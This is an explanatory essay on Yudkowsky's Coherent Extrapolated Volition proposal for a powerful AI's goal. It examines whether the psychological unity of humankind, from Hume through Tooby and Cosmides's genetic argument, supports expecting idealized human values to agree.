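# The psychological unity of humankind and the coherence of extrapolated volitions

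## What extrapolated volition is, and what it means for volitions to cohere

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a very powerful artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and a founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in 2004. The AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought better and had grown up further together, and it would act on those wishes to the extent that they agree. It would do this instead of following people's orders or a moral code chosen by its programmers.

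People disagree about God, punishment, animals and what they owe to strangers, so why would their idealized wishes agree? One answer comes from biology. The psychological unity of humankind, which older writers call "psychic unity", is the claim that all humans share the same evolved mental design, apart from differences of sex and age and small quantitative variation. If that is true, differences in what people want may be shallow, and knowledge and reflection may remove them. Whether this is a good argument depends a good deal on what "volition" and "cohere" mean, and Yudkowsky used both words in his own sense.

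### Decision and volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

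This case is easy because the imagined Fred differs from the real one by a single belief. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and we ask how he would want someone to write an AI. To answer, he would need years of education, in which he would learn new skills, face moral questions he cannot now frame, and perhaps become more intelligent. Different educations would produce different Freds, who would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for both cases, but CEV requires the second kind of extrapolation.

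He calls the procedure that leads from the actual person to their volition a "dynamic". In principle, it would model each mind in detail, add the missing knowledge, let the person think for a year, and look at their opinions after fifty years of growing up. In practice, he expected an AI to approximate the result and keep track of how far it could trust the approximation. He proposed three measures for this, which he described as ad hoc.

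Spread is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and the outcome depends on events that nobody can compute, their volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B as soon as he heard the facts, so the distance is short. It would be medium if he needed long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious, and long if his present self found the conclusion incomprehensible.

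### The extrapolation conditions

Yudkowsky illustrates each of the four idealizing changes with an everyday example. The example for "knew more" is Fred and the diamond. The example for "thought faster", which also covers thinking more intelligently, is a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, the person would see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it.

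Yudkowsky illustrates the third condition, that people "were more the people we wished we were", with Fred, who has decided to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others and must be stopped, but this is a rationalization of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated less, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, while noting that this is an extrapolation of medium distance. The fourth condition, having "grown up farther together", is included because people become who they are among other people. An extrapolation of what each person would decide alone would miss the argument and social pressure that, Yudkowsky hoped, help to make people kinder.

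More knowledge and faster thought mostly correct a person's instrumental values, the things wanted as means to something else. Fred, for example, still wants the diamond and only changes which box he chooses. The other two conditions can change terminal values, the things wanted for their own sake, and the definition doesn't guarantee that they change everyone's in the same direction. Yudkowsky recognized that the wish to be a better person can shrink or enlarge the spread of someone's volition, since a person may be unsure what kind of person to become, and the answer may affect millions of later decisions.

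Under two further clauses, the extrapolation should count only those desires that people would want it to count, and it may rewrite or replace itself if that is what they would want. CEV is thus a starting procedure, which Yudkowsky calls an "initial dynamic", for finding out what arrangement humanity wants, and that might be something other than CEV.

### What it takes to cohere

Extrapolated volitions cohere on a question when many of them strongly agree, are neither muddled nor spread on that question, and are not countered by strong disagreement. Coherence rises as more people agree and falls as more object, though muddled objections count for less. It also rises when people feel more strongly and when their philosophy is more settled. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and unmuddled preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%.

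Coherence is therefore a matter of degree, and humanity may have it on one question and lack it on the next. Coherence should also be easier to block than to create. Yudkowsky asks for little consensus where the AI would only keep humanity out of some narrow range of futures, and for much more where it would steer humanity into one. Distance and spread weaken the case for requiring something much faster than the case for forbidding something. Suppose that people's very distant future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to press cheesecake on people now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

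Yudkowsky and others later restated the idea with two plainer examples in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on the explanatory site Arbital. Nearly all extrapolated people might agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips (the standard example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal), but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then stop people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

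On this reading, CEV can work with rather little agreement. In 2004 Yudkowsky guessed that people would want only "emergency first aid" for civilization, which does not require predicting individuals exactly. He thought it might be enough for an AI to be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated people would agree to some proposition, but he named no general threshold. By his own account, two days after writing his rules for weighing agreement, he had come to see them as features of a society that people might later choose to live in, not necessarily as part of the starting procedure. He worried that requiring near-unanimity would leave humanity unable to change the programmers' first attempt.

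The 2004 paper accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, and holds that the AI must not force an agreement that does not exist. Its designers may try extrapolating further, or taking the steps in one other order, but if that fails, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. The Arbital article holds that the AI should leave alone the matters on which people disagree. But if a procedure found no coherent sense in which people want not to be turned into paperclips, the article holds that its designers should suspect they had picked a silly way of construing what people want. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it makes the minimal claim, that human wishes cohere on something, nearly impossible to refute. The question worth arguing over is how far coherence extends beyond not wanting to die.

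In an August 2008 comment, Yudkowsky corrected a misreading of the name. He said "coherent" means that a Friendly AI (FAI), his term for an AI that is safe and does good, "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition must be coherent. The comment is reproduced in Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on a site for alignment researchers. Where the extrapolation could settle in several different places, the AI should keep acceptable options open rather than choose among them. This applies even to a single extrapolated human, so incoherence can arise within one person as well as between people. Usage has since loosened. The April 2026 version of LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an entry on the rationalist forum that Yudkowsky founded, notes that people often use "CEV" for one person's idealized wants. The stricter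 term is the person's extrapolated volition, with "coherent" reserved mainly for the combination of many people's volitions. The entry also lists the possibility that human values do not converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

So the word is an instruction to the AI, and any prediction that people will agree needs separate support. Agreement also wouldn't guarantee a good result. Yudkowsky considered a case in which 80% of humanity forms one coherent bloc of selfish people and votes to disenfranchise the kinder 20%. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then construed it, and he declined to rule it out by design because programmers who fix the outcome in advance replace humanity's will with their own.

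### The argument from shared design

The case for expecting agreement on the ground of psychological unity is a reconstruction. No single text states it whole. Put together from what Yudkowsky wrote between 2004 and 2008, it has five steps:

1. All humans share the same complex adaptations, that is, evolved features such as the eye, which many genes build and whose parts work only together.
2. The mental capacities that produce people's values are complex adaptations.
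3. So differences in values come mostly from differences in factual belief, errors of reasoning, circumstances and small quantitative variation.
4. Extrapolation removes those differences.
5. What remains agrees enough for an AI to act on.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (June 2008). It relies on a genetic argument that the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides published in 1990, and it does not mention CEV. Steps 3 and 4 draw on his *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (August 2008), which traces moral disputes largely to mistakes of fact and to arguments that one side has not yet heard, and recommends treating other humans as people who share one's moral frame of reference. Step 5 is the hope of the 2004 essay. In the comments under the August post, Yudkowsky defended the unity of human brains and appealed to CEV, but even there he did not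 set out the chain from one to the other. He also did not hold the conclusion in its strongest form. The Arbital page acknowledges that humans probably do not all embody the same implicit moral questions.

The argument is not a deduction. Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone, since a capacity that everyone shares could still produce different ends in people with different experiences, and no further fact would correct those differences. If "circumstances" includes upbringing, step 4 also requires extrapolation to undo the effects of upbringing, and of the four conditions only "grown up farther together" looks suited to that. Small quantitative variation raises a similar difficulty. Two people who know all the same facts may still care about fairness to different degrees, so step 4 needs a reason why reflection would close the gap or why the gap is too small to matter.

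The argument distinguishes three claims that are often confused. The first, asserted in steps 1 and 2, is that everyone has the same mental mechanisms. The second is that everyone has the same values. The first can be true and the second false, since people with the same apparatus for tasting food and learning what to like still order different pizzas. The third is that the world could grant everyone's wishes at once, which is independent of the second. Diners with different tastes can all have what they want if the kitchen is large enough, but two parents who each want their own child to have the last place at a school cannot both get it, even though they want the same thing in one sense. Philosophers call such a desire indexical because its object depends on who holds it.

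Coherence concerns what people would want the AI to do, so it differs slightly from all three. The diners could strongly agree that the AI should let each of them choose a topping, even though they share no favourite. The parents share a desire, but they would give the AI opposite instructions about the place unless both preferred a fair procedure, such as a lottery, to the risk of losing outright.

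## Before 1990: the claim that all human minds are alike

The belief that people everywhere have the same kind of mind is much older than the genetic argument for it. Most who held it did not conclude that people want the same things. The philosopher who came closest concluded only that people morally approve of the same things.

### Hume's two claims

In section VIII of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume holds that human nature has the same principles in all nations and ages. He traces everything people have ever done to ambition, avarice, self-love, vanity, friendship, generosity and public spirit, mixed in different proportions. He therefore thinks we can learn how the Greeks and Romans felt and lived by studying the French and the English. He says that if a traveller described a people without avarice, ambition or desire for revenge,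 we would call him a liar as confidently as if he had reported centaurs.

Hume wants to show that actions follow from motives as regularly as effects follow from causes in physics. This requires people to be predictable, which they can be without agreeing. Several of the passions on his list set people against one another. He also says that people with different characters and opinions will act differently in the same circumstances, and that custom and education mould the mind from infancy. His argument doesn't imply that a Roman senator and an English merchant would, on reflection, want the same world.

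Hume goes further at the start of the section. He argues that because the faculties of the mind are naturally alike, people who dispute a question of common life for centuries must be attaching different meanings to their words. He applies this to the quarrel over free will, which he expects a few clear definitions to end. This early attempt to explain disagreement away by appeal to a shared mind is unconvincing. The disputants might also differ in what they care about, and the quarrel over free will continued after he offered his definitions.

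Hume infers shared values from shared psychology in section IX of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He assumes only that everyone has some benevolence, perhaps too little to move a finger, but enough to make them prefer what helps mankind to what harms it when everything else is equal. He then asks which passion could be the basis of morality. A man who calls another his enemy speaks from his own situation, but if he calls him vicious, he expects every hearer to agree. So the passion must be one that everybody has, and it must recommend the same object to everybody. Ambition fails the second requirement because the same event will not satisfy two ambitious men. As Hume writes, "One man's ambition is not another's ambition". Benevolence, which he also calls "humanity", meets both requirements, because it leads everyone to approve of the same conduct.

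Hume's argument is better than inferring like values directly from like minds. He sees that two people can be rivals because they share a passion, so he bases agreement on the one sentiment whose object does not depend on who feels it. His conclusion therefore covers only moral approval. An extrapolated volition includes everything a person would want, so it also includes ambition and vanity unless the person would rather be without them.

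Hume also tries to explain how the common sentiment gains strength. In a footnote, he contrasts a "savage", who hates his opponent in battle for ever, with people accustomed to society, who reflect that the opponent is serving his own country and that they would do the same in his place. Yudkowsky has much the same hope for people who had "grown up farther together". Hume's only evidence that society has this effect is his own observation of polite society.

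Many Christians admired celibacy, fasting, penance and self-denial, an obvious counterexample to Hume's theory, on which these are useless or worse. Hume classes these "monkish virtues" as vices and blames superstition and false religion for the admiration. If he is right, the monk resembles Fred, who asked for the wrong box, and would change his mind if he knew more. But a monk might prize self-denial whether or not God rewards it, and Hume offers no way to tell this monk from one who would change his mind. Hume ends the discussion with a doubt about his own theory, suspecting that if something so obvious were true, everyone would have accepted it long ago.

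### One mind, many customs

In the nineteenth century the sameness of human minds became a working assumption of ethnology. Adolf Bastian (1826–1905), a German doctor who travelled the world and later directed the ethnological museum in Berlin, was struck by how often similar myths and customs turned up among peoples with no known contact. Other scholars supposed that these had spread from a common source, but Bastian thought the human mind produces the same limited stock of "elementary ideas" everywhere, and this is what he meant by psychic unity. In his view, travellers never observe an elementary idea by itself, only "folk ideas", the particular forms that a people's surroundings and history have given to the elementary ones.

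The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* retells a story from the Greek historian Herodotus that shows how Bastian's scheme works. The Persian king Darius asked some Greeks at his court what would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they answered that no price would. He then asked a group of Indians what would make them willing to burn theirs, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus concluded that custom rules everything. On Bastian's scheme, one could say instead that both groups share an elementary idea, that children owe something to a dead father, and express it in two local forms.

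Both descriptions fit, which makes it hard to treat elementary ideas as evidence of shared values. If we describe any two customs abstractly enough, we can find an idea they have in common. But the Greeks wanted to burn their dead fathers, and Darius would not have consoled them by pointing out that eating the bodies expresses the same idea. At most, the two groups might agree that each should treat its own dead in its own way.

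Franz Boas (1858–1942), who worked under Bastian in Berlin and later became the leading figure in American anthropology, put the two halves together more forcefully. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911) he attacked the common opinion that non-European peoples had inferior minds. Travellers had reported, for instance, that such people could not control their impulses. Boas replied with the case of a starving Inuit community whose religious rules forbid it to touch the seals lying on the ice. Obeying that rule takes a great deal of self-control, but a European visitor may not notice it, because people exercise self-control where their own customs require it.

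Boas and his students became better known for stressing the variety of custom than the unity of mind. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* summarizes a hostile history by the political writer Dinesh D'Souza that traces cultural relativism to them. Psychic unity is compatible with cultural relativism and even lends support to it. If all peoples have equal minds, inheritance cannot explain why their customs differ so much, so learning must. Someone who accepts both the unity and the variety must therefore think that upbringing strongly affects what people come to value, which makes it harder to predict agreement from psychic unity.

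Boas also doubted that outwardly similar acts are always comparable. He mentions a youth who kills his father before the father grows weak with age, so that the father can live vigorously in the next world. Boas thought it improper to compare this son psychologically with a man who kills an enemy in revenge, because their motives are so different. The example raises the possibility that many moral differences are really differences in belief.

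### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt, an American moral philosopher, set out to test that possibility. His *Ethical Relativism* (1967) uses nearly the same example. One group approves of children killing their feeble parents and believes that the parents' welfare in the afterlife depends on it, while another group condemns the practice. Both may accept that a child should do whatever the parent's long-run welfare requires. Brandt calls a disagreement "fundamental" only if it would survive complete agreement about the properties of the thing in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 1952 passage in which he noted that bare reports of cultures holding different opinions cannot settle whether such disagreements exist. These reports rarely include the beliefs behind the opinions.

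So Brandt did his own fieldwork among the Hopi, a Native American people of the American Southwest, and published the results as *Hopi Ethics* (1954). John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues describe his best-known case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long. An informant told Brandt that the birds sometimes got tired and died, and that nobody objected. Brandt expected many white Americans to object, and he looked for a difference of belief that would explain this, such as the Hopi thinking that animals feel no pain or are rewarded after death for their suffering. He found neither belief. He concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude", since groups can judge a thing differently while holding the same beliefs about it.

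The evidence is good but not decisive, because Brandt ruled out only the explanations he could think of. A person can also believe that a bird feels pain and rarely think about it. Brandt's later standard was what someone would judge if "vividly informed", and a Hopi adult who agreed in an interview that birds suffer may not have met it. That adult's white American critic may not have met it either, since he may never have thought much about slaughterhouses. The case is a serious obstacle to the view that correcting false beliefs would be enough to bring people into agreement. It is weaker evidence against the four extrapolation conditions combined, because nobody has observed Hopi and other Americans who grew up together for as long as Yudkowsky imagines.

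The findings also matter for ideal-observer theories, on which an act is wrong if a fully informed and impartial person would disapprove of it. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, quotes the version in *Hopi Ethics*, on which to call an act wrong is to say that I would feel obligated not to do it if I were "normal, impartial, and fully informed". Here "I" refers to the speaker. A Hopi father who finds nothing wrong with the game and a visitor who condemns it could then both be right, because each is talking about his own idealized self.

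Harman sets out an objection that he credits to the philosopher Charles Stevenson. Two people arguing over abortion think they disagree, but on this analysis each is only making a prediction about themselves, and both predictions may be true. Brandt abandoned the analysis in *Ethical Theory* (1959). A philosopher who prefers a single ideal observer for everybody avoids the objection, but must say which attitude to the birds that observer would have, and why. In 1967 Brandt considered a similar case, in which some people see equal welfare as a basic right and others don't care about it, although both groups have the same beliefs about its consequences. He concluded that if both groups are already impartial, more information would probably change nobody's mind, and one might cautiously accept that this method cannot resolve every ethical dispute.

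Such a result is less of a problem for CEV than for an ideal-observer theory, because CEV does not require people to agree on everything. But disagreement about the birds differs from disagreement about pizza toppings. Someone who objects to the game wants the children to stop, and being free not to play it herself does not satisfy her. If an AI leaves the matter alone because humanity is divided, the children can continue the game even though she wants it stopped.

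The main reply to Brandt came from the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams in 1997. She borrows the idea of "situational meaning" from Gestalt psychology, which studied how people perceive things as organized wholes. She argues that practices and utterances have meanings peculiar to their cultural setting, so we cannot be sure that a Hopi and an outsider who seem to disagree about the same game are judging the same thing. She thinks that no one who claims cultures disagree irresolvably can overcome this difficulty.

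Brandt had seen part of this problem himself. In the 1967 article he asks whether theft is the same thing in societies with different systems of property, and how one could establish that a Navajo thinks an act morally wrong if one must first find a Navajo expression with that meaning. Abstract questions that leave out the local setting do not help much, because informants may not grasp them. The Hopi remarked on the "hard questions" he put to them. But Doris and colleagues answer in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that if observation and interview cannot establish disagreement between cultures, they cannot establish agreement either. They also think the pessimism excessive, and it does seem odd to suppose that careful fieldwork could never reveal whether somebody minds a bird's pain. Being unable to establish either would be of little use to those who expect convergence,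 since they need evidence that people would agree. John Ladd's fieldwork with the Navajo gives them slightly more encouragement. Ladd, another American philosopher, was somewhat more hopeful than Brandt about the difficulties that disagreement poses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Psychology*.

### Brown's list of universals

Brandt reported that by the 1960s most social scientists expected both fundamental differences and considerable uniformity. Donald Brown, an American anthropologist, made the case for uniformity in *Human Universals* (1991), which sums up decades of earlier ethnography. Many readers now explain the book's contents with a genetic argument that appeared a year before it.

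Brown worked from published ethnographies and earlier inventories, such as the anthropologist George Murdock's from 1945, and counted a trait as universal if he knew of no exception to it. He also re-examined famous supposed exceptions, such as the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi had no notion of time like ours, which later research on their language contradicted. Brown then described the "Universal People", an imaginary society with all the traits that every known society has, and this description became the source of the well-known list. According to an entry on LessWrong, there are over a hundred such traits, and most are so universal that anthropologists don't bother to record them. That is plausible, but it means that a compiler must sometimes infer a trait because no one mentions it.

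A few of the items, sorted by kind, show what people do and do not have in common:

| Kind of item | Examples | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities and emotions | Grammar, empathy, envy | Which language; whose suffering moves people; what they envy |
| Institutions | Marriage, property, rules of inheritance | Who may marry whom; what a person can own; who inherits |
| Evaluations | Distinguishing right from wrong, admiring generosity, forbidding murder | Which acts are wrong; who deserves generosity; which killings are murder |

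An item on the list concerns societies, so it does not imply that every individual has the trait. Nor does it show that the trait is inborn. Every known society uses fire, and Brown's explanation is that fire is ancient and so useful that it spread everywhere. Brandt had made a related point about moral rules: a society that did not rear its young or divide its labour would hardly last, so some uniformity would arise whatever people's minds were like. (Psychologists have since tested some of the emotional and moral items by experiment.)

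The third column of the table matters more for the question of shared values. Nearly every item names a kind of practice or feeling without specifying whom or what it is directed at. The ban on murder is the clearest case, because "murder" means a killing that one's society condemns. A universal ban on murder therefore shows that every society forbids some killings, but not whether they all forbid killing slaves, newborns or captured enemies. Brandt lists cruelty among the things that people universally disapprove of. His own Hopi informants presumably disapproved of it too, but they did not apply the word to what the children did to the birds.

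Some universals do fix the object as well as the attitude. People everywhere like sweet tastes, and sex between mother and son is everywhere either forbidden or unthinkable. But a few such universals contribute little to a common view of how the world should be. One of the best-attested universals, a bias in favour of one's own group, works like ambition in Hume's argument, because everyone has it and it gives members of different groups opposite wishes.

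## 1990: the genetic argument for a shared mental design

Brown showed that certain traits turn up in every known society, but not why they do. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued from genetics that the basic design of the mind has to be the same in everyone. They were writing for personality psychologists, some of whom looked for a universal human nature while others studied how people differ. Since 1966 geneticists had been finding enormous variation within species, which seemed to favour the second group, because if every person has a unique set of genes, it is not obvious that there is one human nature.

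### The argument step by step

Tooby and Cosmides first argue that a mind needs a lot of machinery. Researchers in artificial intelligence found that a program needs very complicated procedures just to move half a dozen blocks around a small area, even though seeing an object feels effortless to us. So the mind probably contains many complicated mechanisms, each specialized for a problem our ancestors had to solve, much as the body has a heart to pump blood and a liver to break down poisons. Tooby and Cosmides call these mechanisms "mental organs", a term they take from the linguist Noam Chomsky.

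The parts of a complicated mechanism have to fit one another. A car runs equally well whatever the colour of its radiator hose, and slightly better or worse with a slightly better or worse part. But a radical change to one part stops the engine unless the engineer changes other parts to match. Mutations are random, so they almost never supply a set of matching changes at once. Evolution therefore mostly proceeds by small improvements to a design that already works.

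Sexual reproduction adds a further constraint. Building a complex organ takes hundreds or thousands of genes, and each parent passes on only a random half of its own. A species that reproduced by cloning could contain several lineages with different designs, because each offspring would inherit its parent's genes as a complete set, but sexual reproduction breaks up these sets. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that only women carried the genes for the uterus, the fallopian tubes and milk secretion, and only men carried the genes for male organs. Their children would get a random selection from both sets and could hardly ever reproduce. This doesn't happen, because men and women carry nearly all the same genes and their bodies use different ones.

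Tooby and Cosmides conclude that people can inherit a complex design reliably only if nearly everyone has all the genes it requires. They think this applies to the mind too, so they expect people to share the same mental organs for the same reason they share the same physical ones. They expect these mental organs to vary from person to person, just as stomachs differ in size and shape but have the same basic plan.

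Tooby and Cosmides explain the remaining genetic variety as a defence against disease. A parasite species may go through nearly a million generations within one host's lifetime, which gives it time to adapt to that host's proteins. If the host's children were clones, the parasites would already be adapted to them. Sexual reproduction gives each child a new mixture of proteins, and rare proteins give the best protection because few parasites have adapted to them. Selection therefore favours a wide variety of proteins, as long as they don't disrupt how the body works. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites in the wooden house cannot spread to the other two, but the layout is the same for the people living in all three.

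On this account, most inherited psychological differences are side effects. Protein differences slightly alter people's tastes, talents, activity levels and emotional thresholds, roughly as if someone had made 10,000 microscopic lesions at random places in each of a set of identical brains. Tooby and Cosmides add that high heritability is usually evidence that a trait is not an adaptation. Having two legs, for example, has a heritability of zero because almost everyone is born with two, even though genes specify legs.

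### The numbers

Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. If a mechanism needs six genes, and each is independently present in 10% of people, the chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Selection can hardly favour genes that work together so rarely.

The calculation can treat the genes as independent because, over many generations of sexual reproduction, recombination separates genes that started out together. Suppose one person has a single copy of each of the six genes, all on different chromosomes, and has a child with someone who has none. The child has a one in 64 chance of inheriting all six. If the mechanism needed fifty genes that assorted just as freely, the chance would be about one in a quadrillion.

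The figure of one in a million is a simplification, since people carry two copies of most genes, but the mechanism is still very rare when both copies are counted. If 10% of the copies of each gene in the population are the right kind and one copy is enough, 19% of people have each gene, and about one person in 21,000 has all six. If a person needs two right copies of each, the chance is one in a trillion.

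The more genes are required, the more common each one must be. If 99% of people have each of fifty genes, only about 60% have all fifty. If 90% have each gene, only about one person in 200 has all fifty. For 99% of people to have all fifty, each gene must be present in about 99.98% of them. These figures assume that every gene is indispensable, and real organisms often get by with a faulty part. But they show why Tooby and Cosmides require each gene to be nearly universal, not just carried by a majority.

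The calculation doesn't apply when the effects of genes simply add up. Suppose each of fifty genetic variants makes a person slightly more irritable, and each is present in half the population. About 97% of people will have between 18 and 32 of them, and their tempers will differ accordingly. Recombination does no harm here, because any number of variants produces a working person. The argument therefore rules out inherited differences in complicated machinery but allows any number of differences in degree.

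### Must the first gene be universal before the second can spread?

Yudkowsky also argued that if gene B works only in the presence of gene A, then A has to become nearly universal before there is much selection for B. A commenter objected that B can spread when only 20% of people have A, provided that B does not harm people without A.

The objection is correct for two genes. If 20% of people have A, and B gives them a 1% advantage but makes no difference to anyone else, B's average advantage is 0.2%. By a standard approximation, the chance that a new mutation escapes early extinction is about twice its advantage, so B's chance is 0.4%, compared with 2% if everyone had A. B also takes about five times as long to spread, but evolution often has that much time. If B harms people without A, however, it spreads only if that harm is less than a quarter of its benefit to people with A.

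Yudkowsky's premise is much more plausible when B depends on more genes. If B needs five other genes and each is independently present in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 has all five. B's average advantage then shrinks from 1% to about three parts in a million, and in a population of ten thousand, chance would affect B's frequency far more than selection would.

Even where the objection succeeds, it may not change the outcome. As B spreads, A becomes more useful, because more of the people who have A also have B. The two can rise together until nearly everyone has both. A difference between people lasts only if something keeps A at a middling frequency. Selection can do this, as it does with the sickle-cell gene, which protects people with one copy against malaria and makes people with two copies ill. The commenter mentioned this gene, and another commenter replied that it is a single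 gene and not a complex adaptation.

### Switches and cues

Tooby and Cosmides allow one large exception, which explains how there can be two sexes. A species can have several complex designs if every member carries the genes for all of them and something selects which one develops. In humans, a single gene on the Y chromosome starts male development. (Tooby and Cosmides thought it was the gene for a protein called H-Y antigen, but geneticists now identify it as SRY.) This gene only switches on the programs for building male organs, which women carry too. In alligators, egg temperature determines sex, and in some ants a larva's diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen.

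Biologists have shown mathematically that a population can contain a stable mixture of "hawks", who escalate fights, and "doves", who retreat. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a genetic switch might maintain inherited personality types like these in humans, but they expect this to be rare. A gene would fix a person's type at conception, before the child could sense whether aggression succeeds locally and develop accordingly. They would call a personality type an adaptation of this sort only with evidence that its traits vary together, that the combination makes adaptive sense, and that the type does worse as it becomes more common. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that met all three conditions.

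Yudkowsky was stricter and allowed only one exception, the sexes. He argued that in any other case the better of two designs would replace the other before both had time to become complex.

A person can carry the genes for a design without developing it. Men, for example, carry the genetic instructions for a uterus but don't grow one. If a genetic switch produced two kinds of conscience, everyone would carry the instructions for both but develop only one. CEV extrapolates from the person who has actually developed, so such a switch could greatly affect its result even if humanity's genes were almost completely uniform.

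### One innate psychology, many manifest ones

Tooby and Cosmides claim that "innate psychology" is universal. They use the term for the inherited mechanisms and the programs that build them, and "manifest psychology" for what these produce in a particular person. The distinction follows the one geneticists draw between genotype, the inherited basis of a trait, and phenotype, its observable form. People with the same innate psychology will have different manifest psychologies if their circumstances differ, and Tooby and Cosmides expect many lasting differences to arise this way.

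One source of such differences is early experience. An infant in a Yanomamö village in the Amazon could expect a life of violent conflict, and one in a !Kung San band in southern Africa a fairly peaceful life. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a child's treatment by its family indicates what its later social world will be like and sets its threshold for aggression, perhaps permanently. They think this may be why abused children are more often aggressive as adults. They also cite a proposal by the anthropologists Patricia Draper and Henry Harpending that a father's absence steers a girl towards early sexuality and many children, while his presence steers her towards later and more selective relationships.

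Their most detailed example is jealousy, which they treat as a hypothetical mental organ. A man who is less desirable than his wife may become jealous on weak evidence, even if she is faithful and tells him so. If unequal desirability predicted infidelity among our ancestors and reassurance did not predict fidelity, selection would have produced a mechanism that responds to the inequality and ignores the reassurance. This is speculation, but it poses a problem for the idea that people's wishes would converge if they "knew more", because the husband could learn the truth about his wife and still feel jealous. He might wish to be rid of the feeling, though, and then another extrapolation condition would apply, that we "were more the people we wished we were".

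Inherited differences affect manifest psychology too. Tooby and Cosmides say that everyone may have the same complex mechanism for aggression, while protein differences give some people a "shorter fuse". A universal mechanism can also respond to other inherited traits. If everyone follows the rule "be aggressive when aggression is likely to succeed", large and muscular people will be more aggressive, and aggressiveness will look heritable although everyone has the same rule. Selection may also have set quantities, such as the threshold for anger, differently in different places. Tooby and Cosmides think it unlikely that the best threshold was exactly the same everywhere, but they expect such local differences to be limited and slow to evolve. They reject the idea that ethnic groups are different types of human being, citing figures that put about 85% of human genetic variation within local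 groups.

Tooby and Cosmides's theory predicts that people will want different things, and it suggests where they will differ most. Selection makes traits uniform where they matter for reproduction and lets them vary elsewhere. People therefore vary less in their wish to keep breathing or avoid pain than in their taste in hats or their beliefs about gods and spirits. But what was unimportant for reproduction in the Pleistocene (the period before farming, in which Tooby and Cosmides think most of our mental organs evolved) may be very important to people now. They have often fought over religion, for example, and the theory gives no reason to expect people to agree about gods.

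### Wilson's and Buller's objections

David Sloan Wilson, an American evolutionary biologist, objected in *Adaptive Genetic Variation and Human Evolutionary Psychology* (1994) that the argument would rule out too much. The philosopher David Buller later developed this and other objections in *Adapting Minds* (2005), a book criticizing the school of psychology that Tooby and Cosmides founded. His chapter *Evolutionary Psychology*, which summarizes his case, illustrates Wilson's point with a small marine crustacean, *Paracerceis sculpta*. Its males come in three inherited sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small ones sneak past them, and medium-sized ones get in by imitating female courtship. All three reproduce equally well. Buller argues that these males could not exist if recombination made inherited alternative designs impossible.

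But Tooby and Cosmides argued only that a long list of separately inherited genes could not specify each such design, not that such designs were impossible. If a single gene selects among three programs that all the males carry, the crustacean is another example of a switch. It would be a counterexample only if the three types differed in many unlinked genes that all had to be present together. Buller also attributes to the school the view that inherited differences never affect the underlying mechanisms of normal people. Tooby and Cosmides were more cautious in the 1990 paper, which allows for shorter fuses and local optima.

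Wilson's point about the sexes is harder to answer. One gene is enough to produce the difference between male and female, and he argued that there could be many other single-gene differences between people. The arithmetic of recombination does not rule this out. Tooby and Cosmides can reply that cues usually work better than genetic switches, but that is a judgement about what selection would probably favour, and the number of human switches remains to be discovered. One gene that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post had in mind was DRD4, which codes for a receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Some researchers had linked one version of the gene to novelty seeking, with conflicting results, and believed that selection had recently favoured that version. *No Evidence for Strong Recent Positive Selection Favoring the 7 Repeat Allele* (2011) disputes the claim about selection.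 In any case, a gene that makes people somewhat more adventurous is not a switch between two designs.

Buller next objects that "merely quantitative" differences can matter a great deal to selection. The sexes themselves probably began with a difference of size, when selection favoured large reproductive cells that stored food and small ones that moved easily over those in between. Tooby and Cosmides had already allowed that selection could act on differences of degree, so this does not refute them, but it does make it risky to treat such differences as trivial. A slightly quicker temper that a biologist considers a detail may also decide whether a person wants an offender forgiven or hanged.

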